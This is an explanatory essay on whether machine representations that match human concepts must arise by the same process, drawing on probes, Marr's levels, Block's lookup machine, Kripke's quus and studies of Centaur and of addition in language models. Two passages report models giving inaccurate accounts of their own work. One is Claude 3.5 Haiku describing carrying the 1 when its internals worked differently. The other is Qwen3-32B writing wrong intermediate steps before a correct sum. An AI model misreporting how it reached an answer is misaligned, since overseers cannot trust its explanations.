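# Whether machine representations that match human concepts must also be produced in the same way

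## Networks, concepts and three meanings of "process"

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. Researchers who look inside trained networks often find internal states that seem to stand for things people have words for. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, collects several such findings, among them parts of image classifiers that become active when a picture contains wheels or grass. Whether such a network has the concept *wheel* depends partly on what a concept is, and partly on whether it matters how the network arrived at the state. A person and a network might both reach a state that separates wheels from everything else, but by different steps and after very different training. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and machine learning researchers disagree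 about whether those differences matter, and they mean different things by the "process" that is supposed to match.

### Layers, activations and training

A neural network passes its input through a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, which goes to the next layer. For a photograph, the first list holds the brightness of the pixels. A layer's output for a given input is called its activation, and each number in it belongs to one unit, or "neuron". The chain can be long. For example, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, has 70 layers, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026).

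Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant, and passes the total through a fixed "activation function". A common choice, the rectifier, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Training sets the weights by repeating a few steps. The network makes a prediction, the training program measures the error, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that should reduce the error. Language models mainly predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Ordinarily, only the error in the output guides these adjustments and nobody specifies what any inner unit should stand for, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the internal states mean, if they mean anything.

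### Linear maps, with numbers

The weighted sums in a layer form a linear map plus a constant. In several tests of whether two systems share a representation, researchers check whether a map of this kind turns the states of one into the states of the other. The following small example of such a map uses invented numbers.

Suppose network A represents each of four animals with two numbers, *x* and *y*, where *x* is 1 for birds and 0 for fish, and *y* is 1 for large animals and 0 for small ones. Network B also has two units, *u* and *v*, whose values look quite different.

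| Animal | Network A (*x*, *y*) | Network B (*u*, *v*) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | (1, 0) | (1, 4) |
| Eagle | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Trout | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Shark | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |

For all four animals, *u* = *x* + *y* and *v* = *x* − *y* + 3. The two networks therefore have a linear match, meaning that one set of weights and constants translates every state of A into the corresponding state of B. They do not have a unit-by-unit match, which would require single units to correspond up to reordering and rescaling. No single unit in B separates birds from fish, since *u* is 1 for both the sparrow and the shark, and *v* is 3 for both the eagle and the trout. But the weighted sum *u* + *v* − 3 is 2 for both birds and 0 for both fish, so "bird" in network B is a direction in the space of activations. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts in general correspond to such directions.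 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts it among the field's core hypotheses and describes it as not yet rigorously proven. A probe, a small model that researchers train to read a chosen property off a network's internal state, is often a weighted sum of this kind.

Two representations can match perfectly under a linear map and still have very different patterns of similarity. In network A, the eagle is at distance 1 from both the sparrow and the shark. Multiplying *y* by 10 moves the eagle to (1, 10), which is ten units from the sparrow but still one unit from the shark. Birds and fish are as easy to separate as before, but the eagle is now much more similar to the shark than to the other bird.

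Researchers use such maps on real networks. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that takes the activation **x** of an image network and computes **Wx** + **b**, where **W** is a table of weights and **b** a list of constants. Researchers fit both so that the resulting similarities predict which of three objects people pick as the odd one out. In one such line of work, most of the vision models matched people poorly before fitting, and a fitted map could narrow the gap. With 1,000 units, though, **W** and **b** contain about a million adjustable numbers, so some of the agreement may come from the fitting.

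Linear maps also cannot pick out some categories. One example is "small bird or large fish", which includes the sparrow and the shark but not the eagle or the trout. Suppose some weighted sum *ax* + *by* + *c* were positive for the members and negative for the others. The sparrow and the shark require *a* + *c* > 0 and *b* + *c* > 0, which together give *a* + *b* + 2*c* > 0. The eagle and the trout require *a* + *b* + *c* < 0 and *c* < 0, which together give *a* + *b* + 2*c* < 0. These results contradict each other, so no weighted sum can pick out the category, even though network A contains all the information needed to do so.

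Stacking more weighted sums would not help, because a chain of linear maps is itself a linear map. The activation function lets a network overcome this limit, and it can be used in more than one way. If *r* is the rectifier, network C could compute *r*(*x* − *y*) + *r*(*y* − *x*), and network D could compute *x* + *y* − 2*r*(*x* + *y* − 1). Both give 1 for the sparrow and the shark and 0 for the eagle and the trout, so on these four animals C and D reach identical final states by different steps.

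### What makes a state a representation

Here, a representation is a pattern of activity inside a system that carries information about something and that later stages use. Not everyone requires both conditions. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term. On the loosest usage, any state that depends statistically on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A more demanding usage requires information to be in a format that later stages could plausibly use. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but a simple weighted sum could recover it only after a lot of further processing. On the strictest usage, a state must affect what the system does next. Baker and colleagues think each usage suits a different kind of research, and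 they do not rank them.

The requirement that a network use its representations seems hard to give up when the question is whether it shares our concepts. If an observer could decode "dog" from a state but no later stage used that state, it would play no part in how the network handles dogs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that machine learning researchers apply the word "representation" to practically anything between input and output. Freiesleben accordingly sets two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part must become active for instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction.

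Comparing two systems also requires choosing a stage. The final representation is the internal state at that stage, which later stages use as input. It need not be in the last layer. The upstream computation is the series of steps that turns an input into this representation, and the downstream use is what later stages do with it.

### What people mean by a human concept

Concepts matter for categorization, inference, memory and learning. This is relatively uncontroversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), but there is more dispute about what kind of thing concepts are. A workable description of a human concept is a way of sorting things that has a role in inference and usually comes with a word. Someone who has the concept *bird* can tell birds from other animals, expects a bird they haven't seen before to be able to fly away, and can talk to others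 about birds.

Being able to sort things into categories is probably not enough to have a concept. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, notes that English speakers hear a categorical difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/ without needing a representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought. Freiesleben is more permissive and avoids saying what concepts ultimately are. On this account, a child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult new problems. She can also learn it partially, for example by managing positive numbers but not negative ones. A concept counts as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. This definition doesn't specify the steps by which the person applies the concept.

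Those steps call for care because people don't have a single way of applying a concept either. Shea separates the concept, a mental representation that refers to something, from the conceptions attached to it, which are the information a thinker uses to categorize and reason. Conceptions include typical features, remembered examples and small theories about causes, and experiments indicate that people draw on different ones on different occasions. Conceptions can also be wrong without changing what the concept refers to. A patient who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles still has a concept that refers to inflammation of the joints, just as the doctor's does. Anyone who demands that a machine sort things "the way people do" has to say which of these ways they mean.

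### Marr's levels and the cash register

Marr (1982), a computational neuroscientist, proposed describing any information-processing system at three levels, and used a supermarket cash register as an example. The top level is what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition fits our expectations about shopping: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not affect the bill, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level is how it adds, which includes how it represents numbers and the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, it applies to them. A typical register uses decimal digits, adds the rightmost ones first and carries. The bottom level is the physical material, such as gears or transistors. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the register,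 even though brains and registers are made of very different material.

The levels constrain each other only loosely. The number thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and some procedures that are easy in the first two are hard in the third. But even for a given notation, there are usually several algorithms for the same job.

Language models offer a modern version of the case. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, the other works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's total computation. *A Geometric Calculator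 Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a different procedure in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model encodes a number as positions on several circles, one each for the remainder after dividing by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and adds on each circle separately. At Marr's top level, the child, the register and both models are all adding, but at the middle level they use different procedures.

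Marr placed representation and algorithm together on that middle level. The dispute about shared concepts requires separating them, because it concerns whether two systems could have matching representations produced by different algorithms.

### Where two systems can match

A person and a machine might match in any of four places, and adding 36 and 59 illustrates all of them.

| Place | What one compares | A child who carries, and Claude 3.5 Haiku |
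|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The answers | Both give 95 |
| Final representation | The internal states that stand for the sum | Equal answers do not settle whether these correspond |
| Upstream computation | The steps leading to those states | Digit by digit with a carry, against a rough estimate and an exact last digit in parallel |
| Learning history | How each system came to add | Lessons and exercises, against training on text |

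Muttenthaler and colleagues note that systems can produce the same outputs from different representations, and different outputs from similar ones. Cognitive scientists call agreement in outputs alone weak equivalence. They call it strong equivalence when the systems also share an algorithm and the basic operations it runs on.

"Process" is a broad term, which Marr remarked covers making a cup of tea. In arguments about concepts it can refer to the upstream computation, the downstream use or the learning history, and a person can consistently require a match in one of these but not the others. Shea describes a leading theory of reference on which a concept refers to birds because learning or natural selection stabilized certain ways of acting towards birds. The thinker's methods of recognizing birds help to bring this about, but they are not part of what fixes the reference. If that is right,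 learning history is part of what makes it a concept of birds, but upstream computation is not. By contrast, the strictest notion of representation in Baker and colleagues ties content more to a state's normal downstream effects than to its causes.

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, show how different the meanings of "process" can be. They hold that intelligence consists in the activity of attempting, failing and revising, but they consider it neither attainable nor desirable for an AI system to run the same algorithm as a brain.

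### Part of the concept, or evidence for it

Two claims about process are easily confused. The constitutive claim is that sharing a process is part of having the same concept. The evidential claim is that a shared process is only a reason to expect the machine's representation to match the human concept on untested cases.

If a machine's state for "dog" agreed with a person's on every possible input but was reached by different steps, the constitutive and evidential claims would lead to different conclusions. If "process" means upstream computation, the constitutive claim implies that the machine lacks the person's concept. On the evidential claim, the different steps would no longer matter, because no untested cases would remain. An experiment that looks for mismatches couldn't settle the disagreement, because there would be none to find. With real machines, nearly all cases are untested,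 so someone who rejects the constitutive claim may still care a great deal about process.

Networks C and D show why, because they agree on the sparrow, the eagle, the trout and the shark but can disagree on other inputs. If both receive a blurry picture that earlier layers score as *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.5, network C computes *r*(0) + *r*(0) = 0 and puts the animal outside the category, while network D computes 1 − 2*r*(0) = 1 and puts it inside. Testing the original four animals again would not have revealed this difference, but examining the formulas would have.

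Learning history can be a similar reason for caution. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, report a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was correct 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. They suggest this is probably because 30 appears more often than 29 in ordinary text, which the model had learned to predict. Someone who had tested only lists of thirty letters would have concluded that GPT-4 counts about as reliably as a careful person.

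Image networks raise a similar problem. Shape and surface texture go together in most natural photographs. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that comparisons on such photographs can therefore overstate the match between people and networks that rely on different features. A picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin separates shape from texture.

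## The arguments for and against requiring a shared process

People who think a shared process is unnecessary start from the fact that each layer of a network receives only the previous layer's numbers, with no record of how they were computed. If a person and a machine reached corresponding states and then used them in the same way, it is hard to see what a difference in how they got there could still affect. Opponents reply with thought experiments about machines that get everything right and still seem to lack something. They also argue that no finite set of tests can show which rule a system follows.

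### The sufficiency argument

The case against requiring a shared process has four steps:

1. Later stages read only the final representation.
2. So if two systems have the same final representation of an input and use it in the same way, everything they go on to infer, say and do about that input is the same.
3. Whether a system has a given concept depends only on how it sorts things and on what it goes on to infer, say and do.
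4. So two systems that share their final representations and downstream use for all inputs share the concept, however different their upstream computation.

Step 2 is nearly a matter of algebra. Write *f* for the upstream computation and *g* for the downstream use. The first system computes *g*(*f*₁(*x*)) and the second computes *g*(*f*₂(*x*)). If *f*₁(*x*) = *f*₂(*x*) for every input *x*, then the outputs agree, and so does every step inside *g*. But *f*₁ and *f*₂ can still be different procedures, just as counting on fingers and adding in columns are different procedures with the same results. (The states of a brain and a network can't literally be equal, so in that case one needs an alignment map between them, and the downstream use has to correspond under the same map.)

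Step 3 is the controversial one, and its best support comes from people who share a concept but recognize its instances differently. Two birdwatchers can share the concept *wren* even if one identifies wrens by their song and the other by their upright tail. A blind person and a sighted person can both have the concept *dog*. If sharing a concept required the same upstream computation, these people would not share theirs, and anyone who found a quicker way to recognize wrens would replace their concept with a different one.

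In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that if a Martian or a robot behaved in the ways essential to a speaker of a human language, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of what the language means, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different from ours. Block rejects the idea that behavior is all that matters, but he agrees that a different internal process wouldn't rule out intelligence in Martians. If we traded with them, wrote for their journals and enjoyed their movies, and only later learned that their minds work quite differently, he thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they weren't intelligent.

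I think these examples show less than they seem to.

Someone who wants a shared process can require the same general kind of process without requiring the same details. Two birdwatchers meet this requirement because they have similar eyes and brains, and both learned about birds partly from other people. Other philosophers reject step 3 because they tie a concept to its learning history. They debate the case of Swampman, an imaginary copy of a person that forms by chance and has no past.

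### What later layers of a transformer read

Step 1 needs care when applied to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers, called a state, for each word or part of a word. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets the state at one word draw on the states at earlier words.

Suppose two networks read "The dog chased the cat because it was hungry" and have identical states at the word "it" in layer 20. If their states at "dog" differ, layer 21 can mix that difference into the state at "it", and the networks may then give different answers about which animal was hungry. So step 1 is false if the final representation is the state at a single word, but it is true for what layer 21 computes if the final representation includes the states at all the words in layer 20.

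Two networks whose states match throughout layer 20 on a prompt can still diverge later in the reply. Each network appends every word it writes to the text and runs that word through all its layers, starting with the first. The lower layers process the new word using their own states for the preceding words, and they may do so differently in the two networks.

The argument still holds if the states match on the prompt and on every possible continuation, since each longer text then counts as a separate input. But this condition is much stronger than a match on the prompt alone, and an experimenter can check only a few continuations.

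### Weak and strong equivalence

In the 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak equivalence (the same outputs) from strong equivalence (the same outputs, produced by the same algorithm and basic operations). Pylyshyn calls the basic operations the "functional architecture" and identifies them by the fact that goals and beliefs can't alter them. For example, a person can decide to add from left to right but can't decide to have a larger short-term memory.

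*Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* describes four kinds of evidence about how a process runs: which problems take longer, which errors occur, which intermediate states appear, and whether beliefs change the process. For a child adding 36 and 59, one could check whether problems with more columns take her longer, whether she sometimes answers 85 (forgetting to carry), and whether she mutters "fifteen, carry the one" while working.

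According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, behavioral evidence can't decide between competing computational models unless the types of state in those models correlate with types of brain state, so psychologists have to study the procedures and the brain together. If that is right, nobody can establish strong equivalence between a person and a network from behavior alone.

Pylyshyn's standard, strong equivalence, is a sensible demand on a model meant to explain how people think, because a model that reaches the same answers by other means doesn't explain that. But a child who counts on her fingers and a child who carries are not strongly equivalent, and we would ordinarily say that both know what a sum is. The constitutive claim therefore needs a separate argument that process matters for having the concept at all.

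### Block's machine

Block offers an argument of roughly that kind, although it concerns intelligence and not single concepts. Its target is the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything an interlocutor might type. Against this, Block describes a machine that works as follows:

1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. The list is enormous but finite.
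2. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine can respond sensibly whatever the interrogator types, but Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it beforehand. Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

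The obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block roughly estimates that an hour-long test would involve about 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences in each of 100 places, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is, and that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. This seems right, but it means the argument rests on our judgment about a machine very unlike anything we have encountered.

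Another objection is that the machine fails once a conversation runs past an hour. Block answers that people also fail if the conversation is long enough, since they die. Someone might reply that people could go on indefinitely with unlimited memory and no distractions. Block welcomes this reply because it appeals to the mechanisms inside people, so anyone who makes it concedes that processing matters.

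Even if Block is right, the argument rules out only one kind of process, looking up replies. It doesn't show that two intelligent systems must share a process, and Block is explicit about this. Psychologism thus avoids chauvinism towards the Martians, who don't work as we do but don't look up their replies either. Someone could accept everything Block says and still hold that a machine can have our concept of a dog through any process other than lookup.

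### A table of internal states

A defender of the sufficiency argument can also accept Block's verdict for the simpler reason that the machine matches people only in its outputs, whereas the argument requires matching internal states as well. A challenge to the argument would need a table that stores those states.

Such a table is easy to build for small problems. For a trained network that adds two numbers between 0 and 999, the table records the state that the later layers read for each of the 1,000 × 1,000 pairs. If each state has 2,000 numbers of two bytes each, the table takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A transformer's table would be a few times larger because it needs an entry for every word position. When the table replaces the lower layers, the later layers receive exactly what they received before, so the network still produces the right sums.

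The sufficiency argument implies that, within the range of the table, the new system still represents sums the way the old one did. The entry for 36 and 59, for example, has the same effects on the later layers as the state it copies. Someone who holds the constitutive claim will answer that the system no longer works anything out, and that the original network did all the adding when it filled the table. Both descriptions are accurate, so the disagreement is about whether "having the concept" should include working out the sum. Intuitions about simple machines such as toasters are not much help here, because the later layers may still do a good deal of processing.

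The table bears much more clearly on the evidential claim. Suppose a researcher checks 10,000 of the million pairs, finds a perfect match, and then asks for 1,000 + 1. The table has no entry for that sum, and the earlier matches don't indicate what the output will be. With an adding procedure, there would be at least some reason to expect 1,001.

These two lessons are easy to confuse. Many people who feel that a lookup table "doesn't really understand" may be picturing a table that will eventually be given a question it has no entry for. If so, their worry is about untested inputs. Only someone who would still object to a complete table is relying on the constitutive claim.

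### Plus and quus

An incomplete table is an extreme case of a more general problem, which the philosopher Saul Kripke raised in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, apply it to language models. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. She now has to add 68 and 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic asks what makes this the right way to go on from her past use of "plus". Perhaps by "plus" she has always meant *quus*:

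- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Counting from 0, plus and quus agree on 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs, and practicing all of them would not settle which rule she meant. More practice with larger numbers would only rule out this version of quus, since another version that departs from addition at a higher number would fit the longer record. Kripke asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus, though he doesn't doubt that 68 plus 57 is 125.

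One answer is that she was disposed to say 125 all along. Barman and colleagues reply that this raises the same problem again, because we can ask how anyone knows that she had a *plus* disposition and not a *quus* one. That reply seems to confuse what is true of her with what anyone can know. A stronger objection is that people are also disposed to make mistakes.

If someone regularly forgets to carry when adding, we want to say that she means addition and does it badly. But her dispositions alone don't determine which of her answers follow the rule and which are errors.

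Another answer is to look at her procedure. She adds column by column and carries, and she never checks whether a number has reached 57, as someone computing quus would have to. The main benefit of knowing the process here is that it can rule out a rival function that her answers can't. The skeptic can still reply that any adder, human or machine, eventually runs out of memory or breaks, and that the mechanism alone doesn't determine whether those outcomes are errors. So knowing the procedure narrows the candidates but doesn't reduce them to one.

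That is enough to support the evidential claim, which only requires a shared process to be a reason for expecting a match. It gives much less support to the constitutive claim. Kripke's puzzle is about people, so it can't show that machines lack something people have. His answer is that a community's practice of correction settles which way of applying a concept to new cases is right. Barman and colleagues see a difference between people and models here, because a speaker faces continuing correction while a model under test is compared only with a fixed set of judgments. But they also note that the practice determines which answers are correct without determining what capacity produces them.

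### Testing addition beyond the training range

Barman and colleagues studied this puzzle by training language models on 50,000 addition problems with numbers up to a certain length, then testing them on longer ones. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Some models received ordinary text. Others also received numerical features, plus training that encouraged their internal states to encode digits and carries. One received markers showing which column each digit was in.

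| Model (longest numbers in training) | Help given | Lengths seen in training | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (15 digits) | None | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (15 digits) | Numerical features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (20 digits) | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (20 digits) | Numerical features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
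| Qwen3-0.6B (20 digits) | Column markers | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B (30 digits) | None | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B (30 digits) | Numerical features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy without help drops far too steeply for occasional slips to explain. If the model followed the addition rule but got enough digits wrong to score 94% on the trained lengths, it should still get roughly 90% of answers right at 17 digits. It gets about 0.1% right. In that respect it behaves more like a system computing quus, although its wrong answers are not all 5.

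The experimenters also trained a linear probe to predict the last digits of the first number, the second number, and their sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal state at the point where the answer begins. They used 12,000 pairs of numbers between 0 and 999 and kept a quarter of the pairs for testing. Guessing would be right 10% of the time for each digit.

| Llama-3.2-1B | First number | Second number | Sum |
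|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 87.0% | 98.1% | 12.7% |
| With numerical features | 99.6% | 99.8% | 84.8% |

In the model without help, the probe recovers both numbers but hardly recovers their sum. A state that holds both numbers side by side contains everything needed to work out the sum, but a linear probe won't find the sum in it. The probe decodes each digit as a position on a circle. If the last digits of the two numbers sit at angles α and β, the last digit of their sum sits at α + β, and cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. A linear probe can't compute these products, because they are not weighted sums of the separate coordinates. The result fits a network that has collected the two numbers but not yet combined them, at least not in a form the probe can detect.

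The second row matters more for the argument about process, because a good match in the final representation on familiar inputs was a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. The extra training made the sum much easier to read from the model's state, and on numbers up to 999 the state looked far more like a representation of the sum. But the same model still got only 0.1% right on numbers three or four digits longer than any in training.

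Barman and colleagues point out that this conclusion is limited because longer numbers test both the model's ability to represent them and its ability to add them, and the probes don't fully separate the two. Representation seems to be a large part of the problem, because the column markers contain no instructions for adding or carrying and still raised accuracy on the longest numbers from 0 to 34.2%.

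### Giving a model the rule

In a further test, the experimenters wrote the rule into the prompt, asking models to add one column at a time, carry, and write out every intermediate state before giving the sum. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% correct at 5 digits to 0% at 35. Qwen3-32B scored 90% at 5 digits, 39% at 35 and 28% at 50.

A quus-like rule would be unlikely to produce the Qwen3-32B figures. A system that got 2.5% of digits wrong, regardless of problem length, would score about 88%, 41% and 28% at those three lengths. Such a gradual decline is compatible with the model adding by a general rule, though it doesn't show that the model does so. A person adding numbers of up to 50 digits without checking might show a similar decline.

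The model was not following the rule in the prompt, however. With 5-digit numbers, only 24 of its 90 correct sums came with a correct sequence of states. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a zero for every digit of the result, reached a final state that would have returned 100,000, and then gave the correct answer, 96,460. As with Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1, the written steps did not show how the model reached its answer. Comparing upstream computation therefore requires looking at the model's internal states.

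Barman and colleagues also gave models 214 pairs of word problems that shared a formula. In one pair, the formula (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d* gives the income from a day's eggs and from a laboratory's ceramic blanks. The model had to state the formula for the first problem and then apply it to the second. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B did about equally well when they solved the second problems directly (90.2% and 91.6%), but they scored 72.0% and 86.9% when they used their own formulas. So two systems with nearly the same outputs differed in a skill that might be considered part of understanding the problem.

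Qwen3-32B's score on the second step fell to 43.5% when the quantities had up to 13 digits. It scored only 45.3% when it solved the same problems directly from the same labeled quantities, so most of the drop probably comes from arithmetic with long numbers rather than a failure to apply the formula.

All of these models had downloadable weights, several were small, and the experimenters turned off the Qwen models' extended reasoning in the prompted tests. The results are therefore weak evidence about what the strongest current systems can do, but they show that a model can match people closely on one range of cases and fail just outside it.

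### Three grades of equivalence

Pylyshyn's two categories leave a wide gap, since a system that does more than match outputs may still fall far short of sharing an algorithm with the brain. Richardson and colleagues propose a category in between, which they call "strong" equivalence, and they rename Pylyshyn's strong equivalence "hard".

| Grade | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Weak | Outputs |
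| Strong, in the new sense | Seven features of the activity that leads to the outputs |
| Hard (Pylyshyn's "strong") | The algorithm and the basic operations |

The seven features describe how someone works on a problem. The solver makes attempts and revises them, returns to the material over time, tolerates uncertainty, and responds to difficulties in the material. The solver also judges which problems are worth pursuing, answers to other people, and changes as a result of the work. Two systems can produce these features by quite different means, so a brain and a computer could be strongly equivalent in this sense without sharing an algorithm.

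This fits a mathematician working on a proof better than it fits someone applying a concept such as *dog*. A person recognizes a dog in a fraction of a second, with no drafts and no dialogue, and nobody denies that the recognition is the person's own. Richardson and colleagues are defining intelligence, and someone could accept their definition without taking a view on whether a network's quick classification uses our concept.

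A harder problem is how to measure the seven features, which Richardson and colleagues propose to score from how a solver behaves during a task. Block's programmers could write false starts, doubts and revisions into their strings, and the machine would then score well while still only looking things up. If so, strong equivalence in the new sense risks becoming weak equivalence over a longer stretch of output. Richardson and colleagues do distinguish carrying out a feature from merely displaying it. One of their proposed tests also removes a machine's stored record of an earlier session to see whether it still approaches the problem differently. This test partly answers the objection because it interferes with the machine, whereas their other probes only observe it.

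### What Centaur shares with people

Richardson and colleagues apply their grades to Centaur, a language model described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models do, and it also predicts choices when experiments use new cover stories, modified tasks or entirely new domains. It is a good test case because it matches human outputs over an unusually wide range of tasks.

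Richardson and colleagues argue that Centaur achieves a high degree of weak equivalence and some similarity of process, but not strong equivalence. They cite work in which slight changes in wording altered a task's meaning for people but not for the model. In other work, the model often still fit people's choices after researchers removed the instructions or made them misleading. A participant who never saw the instructions would presumably behave differently, so Centaur seems to draw on something other than the instructions' meaning.

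*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared about 100 people with agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 short tasks. On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. The researchers trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart on those 13 tasks, and measured how often a classifier ranked a random person as more human than a random agent. Classifiers given only the scores did so with probability 0.55, where chance is 0.5. Classifiers given features such as the order of clicks, or whether a player repeats a choice after a win, reached 0.88.

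Centaur accepts only text, so Rmus and colleagues compared it with people on only three tasks. Its average distance from people on the process features was 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for the three agents, and a classifier labeled 44% of its runs as human. When the researchers trained other models on a task's process features, the distance fell to 0.22. On tasks outside that training it was 0.66, slightly worse than the 0.62 for models trained only to imitate people's choices. Training on process features therefore produced a match that held mainly on the tasks used in that training.

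These "process features" are patterns in behavior, so they can't show directly which algorithm Centaur runs. They are still useful evidence, because a system that makes the same choices as people by a different process will often differ from them in the order and timing of what it does. On these features, Centaur differed from people in degree.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) go further in *Not Even Wrong*. They credit Centaur with bringing a huge body of data into one format, but call it a model of behavior without cognition because it proposes no cognitive mechanism. They add that it could learn to fit almost any regular data, including data from imaginary people whose memories grow stronger with time. A serious theory of memory rules such people out. This is a good objection to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, but a weaker argument that Centaur shares no process with people,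 since a trained network has some mechanism whether or not anyone has described it.

In a later paper, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, the same group (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) holds Centaur to Pylyshyn's original standard. They imagine a demon that can infallibly describe the task and procedure behind any experiment. The demon compares all 12,720 pairs of Centaur's 160 experiments and finds them identical, because in each one Centaur reads the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and predicts the next word.

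The demon's description may be too coarse. Centaur's trained weights could carry out different algorithms on a gambling task and a memory task, much as one brain does both, even though its architecture runs text through the same layers every time. Pylyshyn's own distinction between architecture and algorithm allows for this possibility. Finding out whether the algorithms differ would require looking at what happens inside the layers.

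Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that two systems can realize the same cognitive function through entirely different mechanisms, so judging them by outputs alone could fail to distinguish a cognitive system from a non-cognitive one. They object that Centaur's creators assume functionalism, the doctrine that mental states are definable by their causal roles, without defending it. But functionalism doesn't by itself justify judging systems by their outputs. Causal roles include the relations between internal states, and a functionalist could reject Centaur because those relations are wrong.

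Some evidence suggests that Centaur resembles people in more than its outputs. Binz and colleagues report that training it on human choices made its internal representations more aligned with human brain activity, although nobody had trained it to match that activity.

 

The match between brain data and Centaur's units is awkward for a purely "weak" reading, which would give no reason to expect it. Orr and colleagues consider the match speculative and note that Centaur's creators do not map the model onto the brain's larger organization. Even a well-established match would be between states, not between the steps that produce them.

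Orr and colleagues also question whether Centaur meets the weak standard. Weak equivalence means giving the same outputs for the same inputs. But Centaur reads a written transcript of each experiment, while the original participants may have seen pictures and responded under time pressure. In the go/no-go task, for example, people respond to some signals and hold back on others. The data include 463 participants and about 150,000 trials, but nobody had given people the text-only version that Centaur reads, so there was no direct comparison on the same inputs.

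## Giving human names to internal symbols

To compare a network's representation of *dog* with a person's, researchers first have to identify which internal state represents *dog*. They either examine a trained network and label what they find, or build a system with named slots and rely on training to fill each slot with the intended concept. With both methods, the names can be wrong even when every answer the system gives is correct.

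### What a probe can establish

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a study in which Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read places and dates from the states of two language models, Llama 2 and Pythia. A probe for latitude works roughly as follows:

1. Collect place names and look up their latitudes.
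2. Run each name through the model and record the activation at one layer.
3. On most of the names, fit a weighted sum of the activation so that it comes as close as possible to the latitude.
4. Check the predictions on the names left out.

Good predictions in step 4 show that a weighted sum can recover information about latitude from the layer, but not that the model uses this information.

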